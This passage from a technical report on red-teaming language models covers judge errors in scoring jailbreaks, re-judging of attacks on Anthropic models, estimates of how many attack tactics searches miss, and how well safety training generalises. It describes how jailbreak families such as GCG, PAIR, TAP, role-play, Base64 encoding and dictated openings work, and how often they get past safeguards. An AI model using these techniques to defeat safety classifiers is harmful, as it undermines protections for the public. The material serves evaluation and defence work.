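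*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared ordinary GCG with a version that uses a judge's scores to improve its prompts. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply above a harmless one 64% of the time for ordinary GCG and 48% of the time for the judge-guided version, which is slightly worse than guessing. Human ratings of harm didn't consistently rise as the attacks progressed, so the extra optimisation wasn't clearly making the replies more dangerous.

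The most practical remedy is to keep a second judge that the attacker never sees. HarmBench provides one classifier for use during a search and another, with a different base model, for the final results. On the human-labelled replies, the first made 51 errors and the second made 41, but they shared 26 of these, so a second judge removes only some of the mistakes. In the example with 50 attempts, a second judge with an independent 3% error rate would reduce the chance of a false success from 78% to about 4%. If it repeated half of the first judge's false flags, the chance would still be about 53%.

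Adding more judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), different model judges also agreed closely, but they rated the attack as more successful than people did.

Testers need experts to label a sample of the replies to check the judge's accuracy. The sample should include replies the judge passed as safe, because checking only flagged replies can't reveal successful attacks the judge missed. It should also come from the attack under test, since a judge that works well on plain requests may fail on role-play or encoded text.

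Strict scoring rules also help, especially if they list what a successful answer to each request must contain. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* found that its evaluator overestimated the attacks' success when this list was removed. Changing the rules later can shift the results. Bin Safi labelled the replies before deciding how to classify those that explain how to prevent the harm in question. Counting these as evasive instead of as refusals raised the non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points.

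### Re-judging attacks on three Anthropic models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, shows how much a second round of judging can change the results. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful intents, or requests, in ten categories. The study used four families of attack:

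- TAP searches a tree of prompts, here for up to three rounds.
- PAIR rewrites a prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in parallel streams.
- PAP rewrites the request once with a persuasion technique and doesn't use the target's replies.
- H4RM3L applies six fixed changes, such as encoding the request or adding a role-play.

The attackers were open-weight Qwen models that did not refuse requests. One model scored the replies during the search. Five models from different companies then judged again every reply it flagged, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of them rated the reply harmful.

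Franco reports the final success rates and the share of flagged replies that the panel confirmed. Dividing each final rate by the confirmed share gives the rate before re-judging.

| Target | Attack | Before re-judging | After re-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | PAIR | 49% | 7.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | TAP | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | PAP | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Fable 5 | PAIR | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| Fable 5 | TAP | 8.4% | 5.0% |
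| Fable 5 | PAP | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | TAP | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | PAP | 10.6% | 7.6% |

TAP was the most effective family against all three models after re-judging, although it hadn't been the best against any of them before. The biggest change was for PAIR on Opus 4.8, where the panel rejected about 85% of the flagged replies. PAIR may have had more false flags because it had more chances to trigger one. If all eight of its streams ran for 12 rounds, it sent 96 prompts per intent, compared with at most 24 for TAP.

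H4RM3L succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. It applies fixed, well-known changes to prompts, so these rates provide little evidence about how well new templates would work.

Some of the comparisons are uneven. PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 harm subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, and Franco didn't run PAIR or H4RM3L on Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 tests also used a newer attacker model, so attacks may have succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 partly because the attacker was stronger. In the TAP search on Fable 5.1, the attacker model scored its own results, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of those the attacker flagged.

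The number of judges that must rate a reply harmful also affects how the models rank. With TAP and PAP attacks combined, Fable 5 had the lowest success rate under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 changed. When one vote out of five was enough, the success rate was 10.4% for Opus 4.8 and 9.9% for Fable 5.1. When four votes were required, the rates were 5.8% and 8.2%. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four each rated between 58% and 67% harmful, so a unanimous vote depended mostly on Gemini.

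Fable 5's low success rate partly reflects its frequent empty replies. It gave a non-empty reply to 56.1% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded about as often on Fable 5 (9.7%) as on Opus 4.8 (10.1%). PAP still succeeded much less often on Fable 5 (0.7%) than on Opus 4.8 (3.1%) or Fable 5.1 (9.5%).

The panel could remove false successes but couldn't find successes that the first judge had missed, so the final rates may be too low. Franco hasn't had people check a large sample, so errors that all the judges share could also make the rates too high. In a small manual check of replies from Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the confirmed successes opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then gave the requested information, so a reviewer who read only the first lines would have marked them as safe.

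## Estimating how many kinds of attack a search has missed

Even a perfect judge only shows which of the attempted attacks worked. Suppose a search against the colour model records 1,000 successes in 2,000 attempts. Of those successes, 970 use teaching scenes like the greengrocer's, and ten each use crossword clues, translation exercises and false claims of authority. The success rate is 50%, the same as if each of the four tactics had succeeded 250 times.

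Ecologists have a similar problem when they describe the variety of species in a place, and one of their measures works for tactics too. If p_i is the share of successes that use tactic i, the effective number of tactics is

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

This gives 4 for the even search and about 1.2 for the lopsided one, but it includes only the tactics that the search found. Measuring coverage means comparing these with all the tactics that work on the target. Nobody knows how many of those there are, so the tester has to estimate the total.

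### How rewording fools measures of variety

Any estimate depends on telling different tactics apart, and the usual measures of variety do this badly. The simplest is word overlap. One version divides the number of distinct words two prompts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The table compares three prompts for the colour model.

| Prompt | Tactic | Overlap with the first prompt |
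|---|---|---|
| A greengrocer teaches a new assistant to recognise ripe bananas | Teaching scene | – |
| At the market, an old stallholder shows an apprentice when fruit is ready | Teaching scene | 0% |
| A greengrocer teaches a new assistant to solve a crossword clue about ripe bananas | Teaching scene with a crossword clue | 62% |

By this measure, the second prompt is completely new and the third is mostly a repeat, although only the third adds a tactic.

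Embedding distance compares meaning instead of words. A language model turns each prompt into a vector, and the distance between vectors u and v is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

This measure would probably place a greengrocer and a stallholder close together. But if the attacker moves the lesson to a lighthouse, where a keeper teaches a visitor to recognise signal lamps, the distance grows even though the tactic stays the same. Song and colleagues measured this effect. An average distance also doesn't show how many different prompts a set contains. If 500 identical prompts are at a distance of 1 from another 500 identical prompts, the average distance is about 0.5, the same as for a thousand different prompts that are each 0.5 from all the others.

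With a grid like Rainbow Teaming's, the tester can count the cells that contain a successful prompt, but slightly reworded versions of one prompt can fill several columns. The greengrocer scene counts as role-play, as a misspelling if it contains a few spelling mistakes, and as a hypothetical if it begins with "imagine that".

Counting clusters of tactics, as WildTeaming does, comes closest to what the tester wants to know. However, the language model that describes the prompts may split one tactic into two clusters by labelling one greengrocer scene "workplace training" and another "a fictional mentor". Such repetition is why Zymet and colleagues' 1,414 successful tactics reduced to nine families.

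A tester can check whether a supposed tactic matters by removing it from the successful prompts and running them again. If the misspelt greengrocer scene works just as well with correct spelling, the misspelling contributed nothing, and the success should be counted with the other role-plays.

### Human and automated attackers on Crucible

Comparing different searchers on the same targets is one way to find out what each misses. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website run by the security company Dreadnode. In most of the site's 30 challenges, users try to make a language model reveal a secret or misuse a connected system. A user who succeeds gets a code that the site can verify, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

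Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand. These rates are per pair of user and challenge, and only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

The gap is hard to interpret because the users chose their own methods. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so part of the advantage may come from trying more often. The labels strengthen this effect because the researchers sorted sessions partly by length, treating those with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after five tries therefore counted as a manual failure. People who can write a script may also be better attackers in general.

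Mulla and colleagues point out another selection effect. People tend to automate the harder challenges because they can solve the easy ones by hand in a few minutes. This probably lowers the automated success rate, but it also explains why successful manual users were so much faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated users. More than half of the "automated" pairs (187 of 347) also included manual sessions, in which the user may have found the idea that the script later exploited. These mixed pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time, and the purely automated ones 76.9%.

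The results for individual challenges better show what each approach misses. Automated users did better on 25 of the 30 challenges and solved two that no manual user did. But manual users solved one that no automated user did, though only one or two people had tried to automate it. The study counts solved challenges, not the tactics behind them, so it can't show how many tactics either group overlooked.

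### Anvil and the bug bounty

Anthropic did count tactics when it compared its automated attacker, Anvil, with human testers. The company pays outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in February 2026 it set a goal of building a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the programme's participants combined. The targets were its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which are separate models that block dangerous requests and replies. The tests therefore cover the model together with its classifiers, not just the model's own tendency to refuse.

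According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's announcement, Anvil starts many separate Claude sessions, which attack the target in parallel and revise their requests in response to its replies. Researchers can give the sessions starting strategies. Like Anvil, an earlier system could return to a previous point in a conversation, but it lacked Anvil's tools for probing the classifier's scores and exploring complex strategies. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while the earlier system completed 75.

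In October, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal. It had compared its automated system with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026, using the same eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 pairs of question and classifier and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

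This is strong evidence that Anvil finds severe jailbreaks quickly, although Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. The human results were also weak on some questions. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others. The comparison uses only the best attack from each side, so Anvil could have won all 24 pairs with a single tactic.

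Anthropic also sampled the attack records of both sides. Claude described the attacks in the samples and grouped them into 54 kinds of tactic, with these results:

| | Anvil found | Anvil didn't find | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans found | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Humans didn't find | 6 | unknown | |
| Total | 36 | | |

Anvil won 23 of the 24 comparisons but used a narrower range of tactics than the human searchers. Its sample lacked 18 of the 48 kinds of attack in the human sample (38%), while the human sample lacked 6 of Anvil's 36 (17%).

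The missing kinds may matter less than one would expect from the numbers. The 18 kinds that only humans found had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil found. But a low score can mean that a tactic is weak or that the people who tried it used it badly. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared kinds, so some of the 18 might also be more dangerous if Anvil used them.

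The rules of a comparison can exclude some tactics. In a separate cybersecurity test, outside experts reported breaking the safeguards in 11 of 22 combinations of task and model. The rules required the protected model to carry out every step itself, so Anthropic rejected nine of these successes after finding that they had relied on helper models with weaker safeguards or none. Anvil succeeded under this rule in all 24 combinations. The rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could also use a helper model.

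### An estimate from the overlap

The unknown cell in the table is the number of tactics that neither side found. Biologists estimate such numbers by capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If 83% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 83% of all the fish.

Here the human testers made the first catch and Anvil the second. Of Anvil's 36 kinds, 30 (83%) were already in the human sample, so the 48 human kinds should be about 83% of the total. If n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the overlap, the estimated total is

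N = n₁n₂ / m = 48 × 36 / 30 = 57.6.

The estimate is this report's own calculation from the published counts, not a figure from Anthropic. Anvil and the humans together found 54 kinds, so by this estimate they both missed about four. If the estimate is right, Anvil alone found about 63% of the kinds, the humans 83% and both together 94%.

Chance adds some uncertainty even if all the method's assumptions hold. A standard approximation gives a 95% range that extends to about 62 kinds in total, eight of them unseen. The assumptions are a bigger problem than chance.

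### Why the true number is probably higher

The formula treats the two searches as independent, meaning that a tactic humans have found is no more likely than any other to turn up in Anvil's search. But Claude and human testers have probably learned from many of the same published jailbreaks, and the starting strategies that researchers can give Anvil may also come from earlier human attacks. This shared knowledge increases the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low. For example, if ten of the 30 shared kinds had come from supplied strategies, leaving them out would raise the estimate of unseen kinds from four to five.

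The formula also assumes that every tactic is equally easy to find, which is false. Role-play is easy to think of, but some attacks depend on a rare combination of ideas. The next table shows an invented case with 100 kinds of tactic, in which the two searches are independent within each row.

| Kind of tactic | Number that exist | Humans find | Anvil finds | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
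| Easy to find | 40 | 38 | 30 | 28.5 |
| Hard to find | 60 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 48 | 36 | 29.5 |

The bottom row is almost identical to Anthropic's counts. The formula estimates 59 kinds, although 100 exist and neither side has found about 45 of them. Both searches catch most of the easy tactics, so their large overlap wrongly suggests that they have caught most of the hard ones too. Anthropic's counts are therefore consistent with a target that has 58 kinds of weakness and with one that has 100. No calculation from the overlap can reveal a tactic that neither searcher could ever find.

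Incentives can make some tactics even harder to find. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier bounty program in which experienced jailbreakers looked for universal jailbreaks. People competing for such a bounty have more reason to refine a tactic that already works than to explore one that might succeed on only a single question.

Grouping errors can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose Claude gave four tactics one name in the human sample and another in Anvil's. The true overlap would then be 34, the estimated total would fall to 51, and only about one kind would remain unseen. If instead five of the 30 shared kinds each combined two different tactics, one from each sample, the overlap would be 25, the estimate would rise to 69, and about ten kinds would be unseen. A tester can measure this uncertainty by having several models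 group the same attacks and repeating the calculation for each grouping.

A sample may also miss a tactic that Anvil used only a few times, so Anvil may have tried some of the tactics counted as "found only by humans". Random sampling wouldn't bias the formula if all tactics were equally common, but it tends to miss the rare ones, which makes the problem of hard-to-find tactics worse.

Finally, the method assumes that the set of possible attacks stays the same between the two samples. Anthropic's comparison covered three generations of classifiers, and a tactic that works on one generation may fail on the next. The 54 kinds also come from records of attacks with widely varying scores, so they may include some that barely work. The method therefore estimates how many kinds of attack testers are likely to try, which isn't quite the same as how many would defeat the current classifier.

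Shared knowledge and unequal difficulty both make the estimate too low, and both are almost certainly present. The estimate would be too high only if there were certain kinds of grouping error or if the two searchers deliberately avoided each other's tactics, so it seems best to treat 58 as a rough minimum. A third searcher with different methods would help, because the tester could then compare the overlaps between each pair and see whether two searchers are unusually alike.

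### Deciding when to stop

Most testers are running only one search and must decide whether to continue it. The number of new working tactics per thousand queries is a better guide than the success rate, which can keep rising while the attacker repeats the same tactics. The table shows an invented search against the colour model, in which the tester changes the attacker after 4,000 queries.

| Queries | Attacker | New working tactics |
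|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | First | 9 |
| 1,001–2,000 | First | 4 |
| 2,001–3,000 | First | 1 |
| 3,001–4,000 | First | 0 |
| 4,001–5,000 | Second | 5 |
| 5,001–6,000 | Second | 2 |

The first attacker finds 14 tactics in 4,000 queries, and the second attacker then finds seven more, although the search had looked finished. The numbers in the first four rows fall because the first attacker had run out of new tactics to try, even though the target still had other weaknesses.

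The tester needs a fixed rule for what counts as a new tactic. If the grouping becomes finer during the search, old tactics will reappear under new names and the search will never seem complete. If it becomes coarser, the search will seem complete too soon.

A run of queries with no new tactics is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each query independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a new tactic, 3,000 queries will find nothing about 5% of the time. A tester who finds nothing in 3,000 queries can therefore rule out only rates above roughly one in 1,000. Successes can follow long runs of failures. In one automated session on Crucible, the first success came on attempt 614. On the site's hardest challenge, only about 0.03% of attempts succeeded.

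The successes themselves also contain information about what is missing. If n successes include f₁ tactics that appear exactly once, the chance that the next success uses a new tactic is about

f₁ / n.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack uses a new tactic is the number of tactics seen exactly once divided by the total number of successes. With 400 successes and 12 tactics that appear once, the chance is about 3%. Many single appearances suggest that the search is still finding new tactics, whereas a search in which every tactic has appeared dozens of times has little left to find by the same method. The formula assumes that the attacker keeps choosing prompts in the same way, so an attacker that learns during the search should restart the count after each major update.

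These figures cover only what one attacker has yet to find, so the tester should try a different attacker before concluding that no tactics are left. The new attacker should differ in ways that affect which tactics it produces. It could use a model from another company, start from other seeds or none, or hold conversations instead of sending single prompts. A different random seed or a slightly larger model from the same family is unlikely to be enough. People with other backgrounds also help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the two government bodies each tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before release, in addition to the company's other outside testing.

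Anthropic's tests show how much results can depend on the attacker. Two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours and over 42,000 requests on a cybersecurity test without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Anvil succeeded every time on the individual tasks that the experts had failed to break. In another test, which looked for leaks of a model's hidden reasoning, human experts needed about 102,200 requests to find the first substantial leak, while Anvil needed 435. The worst leaks that each found were about equally severe. A tester who stopped the human search after 100,000 requests could have wrongly concluded that there were no substantial leaks.

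*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of human testing without a universal jailbreak. That is good evidence about what people with similar skills could achieve in a similar time, but it doesn't show what a different kind of attacker could achieve.

A practical rule is to stop when at least two very different attackers have each made several thousand queries without finding a new working tactic. The tester should choose the number of queries in advance, based on how rare a tactic must be for missing it to be acceptable. For a weakness that could help someone build a weapon, that number may far exceed the budget. The tester should then report how many queries each attacker made and how many new tactics it was still finding at the end.

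## What safety training on known templates covers and what it misses

A developer can train the next version of a model to refuse the templates that a search has found. The search has almost certainly missed some tactics, so the value of this training depends on how well it carries over to templates it didn't include.

### How a developer trains on templates

The developer puts harmful requests into the slots of known templates and pairs each finished prompt with a refusal. If the paired answer consists of tokens a₁ to a_k, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to minimise

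−Σ log P(a_j | prompt, a₁, …, a_(j−1)),

which makes that answer more likely. A model that saw only refusals could fit the data by refusing everything that looks like a jailbreak. Developers therefore add harmless look-alikes, which put an acceptable request into the same kind of template and pair it with a helpful answer. For the colour model, the customer in the paint shop might ask what a tin costs.

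WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*, combines four types of prompt.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Jailbreak | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, both harmful ones and harmless ones that contain alarming keywords or discuss sensitive subjects safely. The attack program rewrote requests of both kinds as jailbreaks, using two to seven of its mined tactics for the harmful ones. Each harmful jailbreak is paired with the refusal that GPT-3.5 had written for the plain version.

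A related method, described in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), takes the refusals from the model itself. It trains the model to answer a jailbreak prompt the way the model already answers the plain request inside that prompt.

### Wording, tactic or request

Suppose a developer trains the colour model to refuse the paint-shop template. The model could learn to refuse prompts that mention a paint shop, prompts in which invented characters discuss objects, or prompts whose answer would name a colour. Any of these rules would produce the right refusals in training, but only the last would also refuse a crossword clue that asks for a colour and still answer a customer's question about a paint shop's prices.

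Models often learn something closer to the first two rules. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studied AI agents trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The agents had learned to react to particular words. Attacks that encoded those words to hide them succeeded 81% to 86% of the time, and indirectly worded attacks succeeded 73% to 78% of the time. The agents also refused when harmless text contained the words.

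*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding trigger words to harmless tasks sharply increased refusals by defended models, while adding comparable ordinary words as a control did not. The models also refused harmless tasks more often when the task came at the end of the prompt.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes for why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can tell the colour model to start its answer with "Of course, the colour is". The instruction looks harmless, and a refusal is very unlikely to follow that opening. On GPT-4, an attack that dictated an eager opening succeeded on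 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when the researchers replaced the opening with a plain greeting.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers. GPT-4, for example, had learned to read Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, but its refusal examples probably contained little or no Base64. Encoding requests in Base64 succeeded as an attack on 34% of requests for GPT-4 but only 3% for the less capable GPT-3.5, which usually couldn't understand the encoded text.

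The table shows the share of the 32 requests on which some of the attacks succeeded, according to the researchers' own labels.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| AIM (role-play) | 75% | 0% |
| Dictated opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on typical refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Previous three combined | 56% | 66% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

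The Claude results show that training a model against one tactic can leave it vulnerable to others. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. Claude even refused a harmless request inside the role-play templates, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the tactic rather than the harm. Other attacks still worked on every request.

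A training set could include every individual technique and still miss combinations of them. On Claude, the three attacks used separately succeeded on at most 17 of the 32 requests between them, while the combined attack succeeded on 21, so the combination worked on at least four requests where none of its parts did.

When safety training fails because it competes with the model's other objectives, a new template can work even in plain English and a familiar format, if it makes refusal conflict with those objectives strongly enough in some new way. Training on more refusal examples would make the model more likely to refuse, but it wouldn't remove the conflict and would probably lead the model to refuse more harmless requests. Wei and colleagues expect larger models to have the same problem, because it comes from the training objective.

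If mismatched generalisation is the cause, new templates should work when they use an ability that the refusal examples don't cover, such as an encoding, a language or an unusual output format. Adding refusal examples that use that ability should close the gap, but each new ability may open another. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) reports such gaps between inputs designed to have the same meaning, such as a request in one message and the same request spread over several.

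Under either explanation, a model may refuse every template in its training data and still fail on an unfamiliar tactic. The test data therefore have to include tactics that are absent from the training data.

### Four tests of increasing difficulty

A developer can test how far the training carries over in four ways:

- The new-request test puts requests that weren't in the training data into templates that were.
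- The new-template test uses held-out templates whose tactic appears in the training data.
- The new-tactic test uses templates whose tactic doesn't appear there at all.
- The new-search test runs an attacker against the trained model and lets it adapt to the model's replies.

Suppose a developer trains the colour model on 30 templates that use role-play, translation exercises or false claims of authority. The table gives invented figures for the share of 100 questions on which the model names a colour. The first three tests use one prompt per question, and the last uses up to 100 prompts per question.

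| Test | Example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New request | The paint-shop scene with a question about limes | 70% | 1% |
| New template | A florist's scene | 68% | 15% |
| New tactic | A crossword clue | 60% | 52% |
| New search | An attacker that revises its prompts | 98% | 91% |

An attacker who can choose the template still succeeds on 91 of the 100 questions, even though the new-request test makes the problem look almost solved. The training may still have helped. If the attacker now needs 40 prompts per success instead of four, attacks cost more and are easier to notice, so the developer should also report the number of queries.

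Small gaps in coverage matter a great deal when an attacker can try many tactics. Suppose training completely blocks 90% of the tactics that used to work and has no effect on the rest. If an attacker tries 20 of the original tactics at random, the chance that at least one still works is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

The new-request test is common because it is the easiest to set up. The consistency-training experiment, for example, trained a model on 100 HarmBench requests rewritten by PAIR and tested it on 100 others in the same format. This test can't measure how the model would respond to a different kind of attack.

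The new-template and new-tactic tests need more careful preparation. If the training data contain a slightly reworded copy of a test template, the result is weak evidence about new templates. To hold out a tactic, the developer has to remove every training prompt that uses it, including prompts that combine it with other tactics. In WildJailbreak, where one harmful jailbreak can contain seven tactics, this could mean removing many prompts that seem to belong to another category. The developer should also check that the held-out tactic worked before training, because any defence will appear to stop a tactic that never worked.

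Training only on plain harmful requests is one way to keep the two sets apart. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) does this, then tests the model on shared jailbreak templates, ciphers, persuasion, and requests rephrased in the past tense.

### Training against one kind of attack

Mazeika and colleagues built a model called R2D2 to see how well training against one attack protects against others. The attack was GCG, whose weight-based search often produces gibberish. Training starts with a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeats these steps 500 times:

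1. The program picks eight prompts from the pool.
2. GCG improves each one for five steps against the current version of the model.
3. The program updates the model to resist the improved prompts, while also training it on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

After every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. For an attack prompt x, the part of the training that builds resistance minimises

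−log(1 − P(t | x)) − log P(refusal | x),

where t is the affirmative reply that GCG is trying to get. The first term is large when the model is likely to give that reply. It is 2.3 at a probability of 90% and only 0.01 at 1%. The second term rewards a fixed refusal.

The closest comparison is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but did not receive this training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours.

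| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% |

R2D2 also protects against some attacks that were not used in its training, including human-written templates. But Zephyr answered most harmful requests without any jailbreak, so part of this gain may come simply from learning to refuse. The training barely helped against the fluent prompts of PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to how little these attacks resemble GCG, and suggest training against several different kinds of attack.

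Adapting to the target doesn't fully explain why PAIR and TAP succeed against R2D2, because TAP prompts transferred from another model still worked on 66.8% of behaviours. R2D2 therefore often failed against existing prompts of a kind it hadn't been trained on, even though its training had used a constantly changing attack.

### What the mix of training data changes

The WildJailbreak experiments varied the training examples instead of the attack. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 general examples with refusals removed, then added different parts of WildJailbreak. The complete version had 50,000 examples of each of the four types. In the table, the first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless look-alikes the model refused.

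| Safety data added | WildJailbreak's own test | DAN templates | Plain harmful requests | Refused look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 1.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% | 54.8% |
| Harmful and harmless jailbreaks | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

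Attacks from WildJailbreak's own test succeeded 1.0% of the time against the model trained only on the dataset's harmful jailbreaks, but DAN templates from another source succeeded 44.3% of the time. The same model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks and answered about a third of the harmful requests that used no jailbreak. It seems to have learned to recognize the style of WildJailbreak's prompts more than their harmful content.

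Adding harmless jailbreaks reduced the success of DAN templates to 16.0%, although the new examples contained no refusals. This is probably because style no longer predicted the right answer, so the model had to rely more on the request. Harmless examples may therefore improve safety as well as prevent over-refusal. But the amount of safety data also changed in this comparison, so the mix may not explain the whole improvement.

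The DAN result comes closest to testing new templates. WildJailbreak's tactics come from real users, who often rely on role-play and similar ideas, so DAN's tactics were probably not new to the model. The 14.0% attack success rate therefore doesn't show how well the model would resist unfamiliar tactics.

Older public safety data covered less. A model trained on it still failed on 27.3% of DAN attacks, even though the data included some DAN prompts, and on 67.7% of WildJailbreak's attacks.

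More safety data also helped. With 150,000 general examples, as few as 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but it took up to 60,000 for the model to respond properly more than 95% of the time, averaged over refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Training on the complete dataset did little damage to the model's general abilities. Its score fell by 1.7% on one test of general helpfulness and rose by 7.7% on another.

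### Holding out whole datasets and attack families

Some newer experiments leave whole groups of attacks out of training, with mixed results. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless requests. Fomin compared the usual test, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets, with one that leaves each dataset out of training in turn.

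The classifier was measured by AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on the left-out datasets, so the share of pairs in which the harmless prompt scored higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

Part of the problem was that 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising a dataset's formatting. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Reweighting the data and adversarial training didn't close the gap. The results show how much a test can overstate a defence's performance when its prompts come from the same source as the training data. They aren't a pure test of new tactics, because two datasets may share tactics, and they cover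 classifiers rather than models trained to refuse.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) found much better generalisation. Its defence selects and rescales a few attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different words. The researchers trained it separately on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks, then tested each version on a range of attacks.

| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
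|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG attacks only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Leaving out two of the three families made almost no difference, which suggests the defence learned more than the wording or tactic of its training prompts. It may strengthen a general tendency to refuse that the model already had. The rejection rates are averages, so they could hide a weaker result on one kind of attack. The defence also refused about one in ten prompts in its over-refusal test, so some of its breadth may come from greater overall caution.

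### Classifiers trained from written rules

A developer can also start from a description of forbidden content instead of a list of attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* after finding in early experiments that fine-tuning on successful attacks didn't reliably generalize, for example from text to code. They wrote rules defining permitted and forbidden subjects, and used a language model without safety training to generate requests and answers for each. They then varied these examples by translating, rewording and applying known jailbreak techniques. They used the resulting data to train one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the reply as the model writes it.

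The user's tactic matters less when a classifier checks the reply. If the colour model outputs "yellow", the classifier can block it whether the user asked through a role-play or a crossword clue.

Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers for chemical-weapons content on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the program's variations. The model blocked 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. This is the strongest published result covered here against new tactics, although the attacks came from a fixed set. Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of variation generally improved the results.

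Participants in a bug bounty spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking the early version of these classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The improved chemical-weapons version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so an average over all users can understate the effect on people who work in the subject.

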